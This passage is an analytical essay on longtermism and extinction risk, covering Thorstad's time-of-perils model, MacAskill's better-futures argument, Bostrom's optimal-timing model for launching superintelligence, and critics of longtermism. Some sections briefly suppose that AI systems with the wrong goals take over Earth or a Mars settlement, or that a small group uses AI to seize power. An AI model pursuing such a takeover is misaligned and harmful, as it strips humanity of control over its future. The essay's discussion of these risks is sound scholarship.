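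If the risk were 2% per century, halving it this century would raise the value of the future from 49 centuries to 49.5, the same gain. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, however high the risk was, so even removing it completely is worth only one century. A high risk makes the project more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but it also means humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway, and these two effects cancel exactly.

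This is awkward for longtermists who argue both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad tries several changes to the model to help them. If later centuries are better, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. If the cut somehow lowers the risk by a tenth in every future century too, it is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

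The change that does help is the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for *N* centuries and then falls permanently to a much lower level, and call the value of the safe future V<sub>safe</sub>. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>safe</sub>

The first part is always less than one century, so the total depends almost entirely on the second. If the high risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the safe future is worth 999 centuries. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16 centuries.

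The first three columns below follow Thorstad's model. The last two are based on assumed populations of ten billion in each century and eight billion today. Cutting a 20% risk by 10% lowers it by two percentage points, which saves an expected 160 million people alive today.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Risk per century afterwards | Value of a 10% cut now | Expected lives | Compared with counting only the living |
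|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | – | 0.1 centuries | 1 billion | 6 times |
| 50 centuries | 0.1% | 0.1 centuries | 1 billion | 6 times |
| 10 centuries | 0.1% | 2.8 centuries | 28 billion | 175 times |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 1.6 centuries | 16 billion | 100 times |
| 2 centuries | 0.1% | 16 centuries | 160 billion | 1,000 times |
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 160 centuries | 1.6 trillion | 10,000 times |

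If the danger never passes, someone who drops longtermism should value the project about a sixth as much as before. That is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of what these projects achieve, so it shouldn't change many priorities. If the danger will pass within two centuries, dropping longtermism can make the same project a thousand or even ten thousand times less valuable. (It might still be worth doing. Thorstad accepts that some projects may be justified by their benefits to people alive today, and the model doesn't count against those.)

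Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, for instance by acting as one instead of as rival nations. But several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people. A united humanity would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as one of those countries has now, and so at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. This would be a large improvement, but still far smaller than the hypothesis requires.

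A second argument, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, is that people will spend more on safety as they grow richer, because they will have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. Thorstad replies that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who worry about extinction think the danger comes mainly from technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one towards it.

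Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. Settlements would probably offer little protection from AI, because it is hard to imagine a system that could take over the Earth but not a settlement on Mars.

These doubts are reasonable, but relying on them is a problem because Thorstad deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. Alexander noticed that many longtermists expect something like this, since they think the next hundred years will bring either an AI that ends civilisation or one that solves most of its problems.

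A longtermist also doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. Even if there is only a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries, the 10% cut is still worth at least 16 billion expected lives, which is 100 times its value to someone who counts only the living. To make longtermism irrelevant to these decisions, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is very unlikely, and the arguments in the paper aren't strong enough for that.

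### Longtermists with other priorities

So far the longtermist has been the one who cares more about survival, but some longtermists think other things matter as much or more. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the value of the future as the product of two numbers. One is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophes such as extinction this century. The other is how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best future that humanity could feasibly reach. MacAskill suggests 0.8 for survival and 0.1 for quality, which are close to his own views:

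Now: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

With certain survival: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02

With perfect quality: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72

On these numbers, improving the future could add 36 times as much value as making sure that it happens. Raising its quality from 0.1 to 0.125 would be as good as removing all risk of extinction this century.

In a supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell define "survival" so that humanity fails to survive if something locks in a future of almost no value, within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals could count as a failure to survive even if it left some people alive. So some of the threats that MacAskill discussed in reply to Alexander belong on the survival side of the calculation rather than the quality side.

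The result depends mostly on the figure for quality. MacAskill thinks that even a world like ours without its worst problems would fall far short of the best possible future. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as the best possible one might put quality at 0.9. Certain survival would then add 0.18 and perfect quality only 0.08, so survival would matter more than twice as much. MacAskill's low figure is much easier to accept for someone who thinks, unlike Frick and Schell, that a future with vastly more flourishing beings would be vastly better.

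MacAskill and Trammell add that preventing a catastrophe may be evidence that the world you saved is badly run. For example, the world might be equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible. A badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If you prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that you live in the badly run world. The future you saved is then worth only 1.9% of the best possible on average, rather than the 10% you might have assumed.

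They also think that work on survival will attract more support from other people. They calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all, whereas hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people in distant galaxies make good use of their resources. This reverses Shulman and Thornley's argument, because if ordinary people already have enough reason to pay for their own survival, longtermists have a reason to leave it to them and work on something else.

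MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against this view is that it is less clear how much anyone can do about quality than about survival. But he argues that people can make lasting improvements to the far future in ways other than preventing catastrophes. His suggestions include stopping a small group from using AI to seize power, giving AI systems good values, and deciding early who may settle space and what rights digital minds should have. Many of these would need international agreements, and powerful AI may arrive before anyone reaches them. So MacAskill claims only that this work is about as important as preventing catastrophe. He also accepts that people have special obligations to those alive today, and that these obligations usually favour survival.

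Even longtermists who care about the size of the future need not put extinction first. Alexandrie and Eden argue in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that, on standard models of population growth, other measures can have lasting benefits of a similar size. And someone who simply maximises total well-being might gamble with survival. Another comment on Alexander's post describes a choice between certain survival on Earth for five billion years and a 1% chance of a glorious civilisation spread across the galaxies, with extinction otherwise. With ten billion people per century, the first option gives 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> lives. If the galaxies could support 10<sup>24</sup>, the gamble gives 10<sup>22</sup> in expectation, 20,000 times as many. Most longtermists would probably hesitate to take the gamble, but they would need some reason besides the number of lives. Jonas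 had one, because he thought nobody may stake humanity's existence on anything.

Longtermists who put preventing suffering first are even further from the ordinary concern for survival. They worry about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, or people might create enormous numbers of digital minds that can suffer. *No, longtermism is not redundant* points out that these longtermists have no "convenient convergence" with people who care only about the present, because s-risks seem very unlikely to affect anyone in the near future. Preventing extinction may not help them, since humanity's survival could lead to the suffering they fear. If they stopped caring about the distant future, they would have to find different work, whereas someone who checks wastewater for new viruses could carry on.

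## Would someone who counts only living people speed AI up or slow it down?

People who ignore future generations can usually agree with longtermists about engineered viruses, because a new plague would benefit nobody. They are less likely to agree about superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. It might kill everyone, but it might also cure ageing, and only people who lived to see the cure would benefit. Waiting until the technology is safer could therefore deprive living people of their one chance of a very long life, whereas longtermists would count a delay of a few decades as almost no loss. MacAskill predicted that some people who care only about the living would want powerful AI soon.

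Bostrom's 2003 argument could justify delaying technology by millions of years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a working paper, he counts only people already alive, and most of the delays he recommends are only months or years. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some great advance in medicine, everyone now alive will die.

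### Forty years or 1,400

The average person alive today can expect to live for about 40 more years. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so if their risk never rose with age they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

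(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%

A 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, which is slightly more than 40.

The general version allows for changes in how good life is as well as how long it lasts. Let m<sub>0</sub> be a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m<sub>1</sub> the risk after a successful launch, and let q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> be the quality of life in each case. Launching at once is then better than never launching if:

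x < 1 − (q<sub>0</sub> × m<sub>1</sub>) / (q<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>0</sub>)

With m<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and m<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400, making life twice as good raises the limit only from 97% to 98.6%. The length of life matters much more. If superintelligence added just 20 years because ageing proved too hard to cure, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

### How long to wait

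Besides launching now or never, people could wait while researchers make the system safer, but some of them would die in the meantime. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Launching today gives everyone alive an 80% chance of reaching the good outcome. After a year the risk will be down to 18%, but about 2.5% of people will have died of other causes, so the chance is 0.975 × 0.82, which is still about 80%. Waiting longer lowers the chance. If the risk starts at 50% instead, waiting a year raises the chance from 50% to nearly 54%, and it makes sense to keep waiting.

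When people value every year of life equally, Bostrom's formula for the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. Removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year corresponds to an *r* of 0.105. If the answer is negative, the best time to launch is now.

| Share of the remaining risk that research removes each year | Risk today: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
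|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow or very fast research favours an early launch, because either waiting achieves little or the work is soon done. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and research reduces it at a modest pace.

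Under this formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, however high it was at the start. Suppose a breakthrough suddenly cut today's risk from 50% to 25%. The best delay would drop from 9.4 years to 2.8, but the risk at launch would still be 18.6%, so living people would use the whole improvement to launch earlier. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had similarly warned that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity.

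Valuing every year equally is a strong assumption, and Bostrom relaxes it in several ways. Many people care less about distant benefits. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%. If AI made life twice as good, the limit would rise. Bostrom also allows for people who think ten extra years matter less in a life of 1,390 years than in a life of 30. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

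| What people value | 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 10% a year | 50% risk, falling by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| The same, but life becomes twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now |
| The same again, but extra years matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

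The last column ranges from no delay to 29 years depending on assumptions that nobody can check, so relying on any single figure in it would be unwise. The other two columns vary less. If research can remove a tenth of the risk each year, people who care only about themselves should wait less than three years when the risk is 20%, and between about seven and eleven years when it is 50%.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

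In the model so far, people could switch on superintelligence today. Bostrom's more realistic version separates the years before anyone can build it from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, they remove 70% of the risk a year for the first four months or so, then 25% a year for another year, and then much less. A pause of 1.3 years would nearly halve the risk. Waiting 1.3 years before anyone can build the system, while research removes 5% a year, would reduce the risk by only about 6%.

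Suppose the technology is five years away and the risk today is 50%. The best pause is 1.3 years. But if people could also speed up those five years, they would do better to reach the technology immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today is 80%, however, they shouldn't hurry at all, and should pause for 2.2 years.

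The pause is more useful if developers test the system and are willing to act on the results. Bostrom considers the same five-year scenario, but with developers who start out unsure how dangerous their system is. He finds that testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

Developers can speed up more easily than they can slow down. A company could pause on its own by using up its lead over its rivals, an option Bostrom finds relatively attractive, but he thinks the leading companies are only a few months apart. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways a government pause could go wrong. It might push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or it might never end. Even a well-timed pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards, if chips and algorithms kept improving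 in the meantime. So someone who follows the advice might help to speed AI up and then find that nobody can arrange the pause that was supposed to make this safe.

### Whose life expectancy?

Old and young people have reason to want different launch dates, which is easy to miss when looking at averages. Suppose, using Bostrom's first timing formula, that an 80-year-old expects to live eight more years and a 20-year-old sixty, and that the risk from launching AI is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. The 80-year-old should want to launch now, while the 20-year-old should want to wait almost 13 years, by which time the 80-year-old would have only a one-in-five chance of being alive. Real 20-year-olds have even less reason to hurry, because their yearly risk of death is already about as low as it would be after a successful launch in the model.

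Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. Many theories of public policy give extra weight to people who are badly off, and he thinks doing so here would make the best launch date earlier, since those people have less to lose and less time to wait.

This depends on who counts as badly off. If about seventy years make a full life and later years add little, the young stand to lose most, and the best date becomes much later. Bostrom thinks extra years seem unappealing in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't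 show that the young should risk their lives to make this possible.

The model also assumes that everyone would receive the treatment. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that it might go only to billionaires. If one person in a hundred got it and the other 99 took the same risk without living any longer, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the limit would fall from 97% to 25%.

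### What else do living people want?

Bostrom doesn't claim to have found the best time to launch, all things considered. The paper leaves out future generations and topics he calls "arcane", such as digital minds and aliens. He writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. On LessWrong he told readers not to fixate on the numbers, and said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". When readers criticised him for counting only existing people, he replied that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He thinks that stance may still be part of a more plausible view, and so is worth examining separately.

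In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He complains that Bostrom can recommend something reckless and then say he was only working out what follows from an assumption. This is a little harsh, since philosophers often explore views they don't hold, and Bostrom states the restriction in his title and abstract. But Bostrom also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating the restriction, and a politician who read only that part could easily take it as advice.

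The researcher Jan Kulveit made a stronger objection, which applies even if only living people count. He pointed out that people care about more than living long, healthy lives. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they can understand.

In the paper, Bostrom had guessed that people's wishes for their relatives roughly cancel out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people may want an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. That seems doubtful, because many parents would risk their own lives to protect a child but would be horrified if the child took the same risk for them. The argument also covers only relatives who are already alive. If Scheffler is right, living people also have a strong interest in other people outliving them, which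 the model leaves out. Bostrom agreed that people don't want the world to end, but said this belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he might never write.

Another commenter doubted that the wish is strong enough to matter. People are having fewer children and keep burning fossil fuels, and in one survey most respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad. This is reasonable evidence that people won't give up much for distant generations, but weaker evidence that they would let humanity end in their own lifetimes for a chance of living longer.

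A small change to the simple model shows how much this could matter. (The calculation is not Bostrom's.) Suppose each person values humanity's continuation as much as *k* extra years of their own life, and humanity would be safe without superintelligence. Not launching is then worth 40 + k years to each person, and a successful launch is worth 1,400 + k. Launching is better when:

(1 − x)(1,400 + k) > 40 + k, so x < 1,360 / (1,400 + k)

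The last column of this table makes the same change to the first timing formula.

| Value of humanity's continuation, in years of one's own life (*k*) | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never | Best delay if the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 8 months |
| 100 | 91% | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 | 57% | 5.5 years |
| 10,000 | 12% | 24 years |

Ordinary devotion to humanity doesn't change the limit much. Someone who would give up exactly their remaining 40 years to save the species has a *k* of 40, which lowers the limit only to 94%. To bring it below 50%, people would have to be willing to give up almost all of a 1,400-year life. Perhaps some would, but nobody has ever had a life that long, so there is little evidence either way.

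The best delay is more sensitive to concern for future generations. One reader of the LessWrong version calculated how long people could wait if they gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, they could wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% rather than 19%. But about a quarter of the people alive today would die during those 11 years.

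A longtermist would wait even longer, until the danger from AI was so low that other dangers mattered more. If other dangers amounted to 5% per century, and a successful launch would end them, the best delay in this example would be about 35 years. So a longtermist and someone who counts only living people would choose delays that differ by decades, even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

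### Is the gamble as bad as killing 97% of people?

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One reader argued that if a 97% chance of everyone dying is acceptable under the model, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet for anybody who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble is worse than the certain killing, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, as Parfit had pointed out about nuclear war.

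Bostrom replied that he had meant the simple model to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how the benefits are distributed. He added that there may be reasons to object to killing a random part of the population that don't apply to letting technology progress. Some people also care about equality in how lives turn out, not just in everyone's chances.

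These are fair points about the 97% figure, but they don't fully answer the objection. A company that launches a system it knows is likely to kill everyone is doing more than letting technology progress. And although the risks accepted in the later models are lower, some are still very high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 21%, even after allowing for discounting and the declining value of extra years. By the reader's comparison, that would be like killing about 1.7 billion people so that everyone else could live much longer.

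Another commenter complained that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a small chance of immortality. If one had gambled and lost, nobody alive today would exist. Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view can answer that people who never exist lose nothing. The answer is consistent, but it may put people off the view, since accepting it means agreeing that their own existence didn't matter.

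### A ban for the sake of the living

Bostrom was partly responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on developing advanced AI. They are among the best-known advocates of stopping, but their case doesn't rely on counting future generations. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's website, they grant that curing ageing sooner would save lives, but reply that "superintelligence kills exactly the same people" who would die waiting for a cure.

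Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the choice between now and never. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it properly, which puts them closer to Bostrom than it first appears. In another answer on the website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone". In Bostrom's first timing model, it is best never to launch if the risk is 99% and research can't reduce it. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about 36 years; if it removes 10%, about 16 years. Someone who counts only living people can therefore support a long ban if they share Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger.

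Yudkowsky and Soares think the sick and dying have better odds without superintelligence. Medical research is making progress with gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and narrower AI systems can speed it up. Bostrom agrees that such progress would change his answer. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people alive now could expect to live to see it anyway. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is. That is a serious gap, because his main results assume that death rates stay the same until superintelligence arrives.

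Yudkowsky and Soares also recommend preserving people's brains after death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. If everyone did this and it worked half the time, half as many people would be permanently lost by waiting, and the best delay in the example with a 20% risk would rise from eight months to between six and seven years. Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that he thought there was a decent chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain. But hardly anyone signs up for them, so unless preservation became far more popular, it would make no difference for most people who die during a ban.

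Finally, Yudkowsky and Soares object that nobody has asked the sick and dying, or their families, whether they want to endanger those families for a cure. Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for "a solid majority of the world's population". Bostrom responded to a related criticism by saying that it can be useful to know how a choice would affect people's interests, whoever ought to make it. But a rise in average life expectancy doesn't give the old a right to risk the lives of the young. Häggström guesses that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life.

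## What do critics say longtermism does to the idea of survival?

Häggström wants the world's people to have a say in one gamble with one technology. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already asked for something similar across the whole study of existential risk. Both worked in the field, Cremer at the Oxford institute that Bostrom founded and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. They call the growing academic interest in human extinction "commendable and overdue", but they object to the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider the field's original and still by far most influential way of thinking.

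Cremer and Kemp criticize an approach that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in posthuman beings, such as enhanced humans or digital minds, who could live far longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermists treat the resulting future as an overriding moral priority. Cremer and Kemp think people who hold all three beliefs end up protecting something other than humanity.

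The critics' main evidence is how Bostrom defined existential catastrophe in 2013. He listed four kinds, and apart from extinction they are mostly ways of missing or spoiling "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. So a long and happy future on Earth, like the one Greaves and Tarsney mention, counts as an existential catastrophe if technology stalls, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone next year would. Posthumans replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe, but Bostrom thinks permanently ruling out that change might be one. Cremer and Kemp complain that this makes the happy future and the nuclear war morally equivalent. Their complaint goes too far, because Bostrom can put both in one category and still think one much worse.

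Ord's definition looks more neutral. It refers only to humanity's "potential", which he wants people to work out during a "Long Reflection", a patient global discussion once the main dangers have passed. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether the dangers have passed without first deciding what they endanger. Ord also counts permanent dystopias as existential catastrophes, and people have to use their values to recognise a dystopia. One of his examples is a society that completely renounces technological progress, which he says would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks".

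That may be true eventually, but his own figures suggest it could take a very long time. If natural risks amount to about one in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 centuries, or a million years. Anyone who wants humanity to continue for the sake of living people's projects, as Scheffler does, would have hundreds of times longer than needed. A longtermist who hopes for a billion years would have lost 99.9% of them. (Existing technology has its dangers too, nuclear weapons among them, so both figures assume that people also get rid of those.)

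Longtermists have a good reply to part of this criticism: longtermism requires neither utilitarianism nor space settlement. Greaves and colleagues left space out of their asteroid example, Ord also appeals to debts to the past, and some longtermists care mainly about preventing suffering. Cremer and Kemp grant that some versions may fit several moral theories. They also describe their target as an "ideal type", so a particular author may hold only part of it. But they argue that other moral theories explain why extinction would be bad without showing that nearly all value lies in the far future. They are largely right, since the reasons Frick and Finneron-Burns give don't get stronger as the number of future people increases. The criticism therefore succeeds against defining existential risk by technological maturity and against presenting strong longtermism as common ground, but it doesn't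 refute longtermism.

Another complaint is about who holds these beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite one survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a broad group that includes utilitarians. In another, of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, with a median age in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual view may be true, but they don't think a small group, much of it funded by a few very rich donors, should choose which risks everyone else will run.

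### What could the doctrine excuse?

Torres's Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) starts from the same definitions and argues that longtermists want humanity to fulfil a "potential" that consists of subduing nature, becoming posthuman, colonising space and filling it with simulated people. The essay compares lifting a billion people out of extreme poverty with benefiting one in every ten trillion of the 10<sup>23</sup> people who might live in our supercluster. That fraction comes to ten billion people, so a longtermist should supposedly prefer to help them. The same reasoning can make ordinary catastrophes look unimportant. Bostrom once described disasters such as the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

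Torres fears what a government might do if it believed that a paradise containing 10<sup>58</sup> minds was at stake, because almost any harm to living people can then seem justified. Häggström had voiced the same fear about political leaders who took Bostrom's calculations seriously. In a second essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres called the view "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

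As a claim about logic, this has force against longtermists who maximise expected value, accept the huge numbers and recognise no limits on what anyone may do to people. Bostrom wrote that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives for certain. But the value of an outcome doesn't settle what people may do to bring it about. A surgeon could save five patients by killing a visitor for his organs, and people who agree that five deaths are worse than one still think this would be murder. Torres acknowledges that some longtermists accept limits of this kind.

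Torres also agrees with more of longtermism than the rhetoric suggests. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres asks readers to care equally about people "whether today, next year, or in a couple billion years henceforth", and to make sacrifices for them, which is also the first step of MacAskill's argument. Torres disagrees with longtermists about people who may never exist. Torres sees a fundamental moral difference between saving a life and creating one, and finds it absurd that a longtermist should have to flip a coin between saving a million living people and very slightly raising the chance that 100 trillion others are born.

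Torres would need evidence of what longtermists have done to show that they are dangerous in practice. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, found nothing extreme in Torres's examples, which include raising money, working with governments and advising people on how to talk to journalists. Brennan adds that people in these circles speak of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it recommends something monstrous. Few of them can say what principle tells them when to refuse, but refusing is sensible because anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

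Torres's best example is Yudkowsky, who would let states enforce a ban on advanced AI with military strikes on data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. When someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent such AI, he answered that enough should survive to form a viable population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". Brennan replies that governments have weighed nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which would also need enforcement.

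Yudkowsky's policy doesn't depend on the hope of reaching the stars. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill all eight billion people alive, a small risk of nuclear war is less dangerous for them too. His remark about a viable population is different, because someone who counted only living people would want as few of them as possible to die and would see no special importance in the number needed to repopulate.

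Cremer and Kemp make this charge more carefully. They don't think most longtermists intend anything abhorrent, but they worry that other people could easily misuse the idea, just as communism was used to justify brutal dictatorships that Marx never intended. Governments have often taken powers in an emergency and then kept them, and the threat of nuclear war left the American president able to launch the missiles alone. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, stopping it might require worldwide surveillance, and he described a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear. The danger was hypothetical, but Cremer and Kemp point out that he published the argument in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a TED talk.

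The danger of misuse would remain even if everyone dropped longtermism. An easily made nuclear weapon, one of Bostrom's examples, would frighten people who care only about their own lives. Schell, who refused to add up future people, had the same worry. Any argument that treats the value of survival as unlimited can be abused, whether its author adds up future lives or, like Schell, calls the stake infinite. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test at least limits what a government can ask people to pay.

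### Seven movements, one acronym

Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later widened the target. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that, in their view, help explain why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system more intelligent than anything that exists. Torres explains each of them in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*:

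| Movement | What its members believe or do | Its place in the bundle, according to Torres |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become posthuman, with far longer lives and greater abilities | The backbone of the rest |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s, with a commitment to "perpetual progress" | Mostly defunct, but the others inherited its values |
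| Singularitarianism | Technology will advance faster than people can follow, perhaps because AI improves itself | The route to utopia |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and re-engineer the universe | Transhumanism on a larger scale |
| Rationalism | A community that grew out of the website LessWrong tries to reason better | Supplies tools such as expected-value calculations |
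| Effective altruism | Its members try to do the most good with their money and careers | Applies those tools to ethics |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | The "galaxy brain" on top |

Each movement grew out of earlier ones, and many people belonged to several. Torres and Gebru argue that the movements share a vision of utopia through technology. In their view, the people racing to build AGI and the people who fear it will kill everyone want much the same future but disagree about how dangerous it will be to get there.

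Torres and Gebru also trace the vision to eugenics. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and Bostrom once listed as an existential risk the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, summarises their 2024 paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which says that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of safety to avoid accountability. *Whose Safety?* (2026) applies the thesis to AI safety, arguing that the promised utopia doesn't really include Black and marginalised people and that fear of an apocalypse makes members of these movements keener to build AGI first.

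The acronym is useful as intellectual history. Brennan compares it to explaining American politics to a medieval peasant, who would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it causes deaths, but both assume that AI will transform the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars.

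Brennan complains, however, that Torres treats the shared premises of a debate as beliefs that everybody in it holds. Some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. In the Truthdig article, Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" first as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and later as anyone with links to more than one. The second definition might include someone who buys bednets on GiveWell's advice and sometimes reads LessWrong.

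The thesis also predicts very little about what people will do, because the bundle contains both people who want to stop AGI and people who want it as soon as possible. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which criticises the belief that technology is the best answer to every problem, notes that longtermism can either reinforce this belief or motivate criticism of it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) is an example of the second. Like Bostrom, it compares delay with extinction, and it concludes that even techno-utopians should go slowly until the risk is negligible, perhaps below 0.001% per century.

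Showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. If eugenicists influenced transhumanism, that is good reason to look for prejudice in it, and Bostrom's worry about birth rates suggests there is some. But that influence has no bearing on whether an engineered virus could kill everyone. Brennan credits Bostrom with the idea of holding back especially dangerous technologies. Torres may favour this idea too, and it is no worse because Bostrom proposed it.

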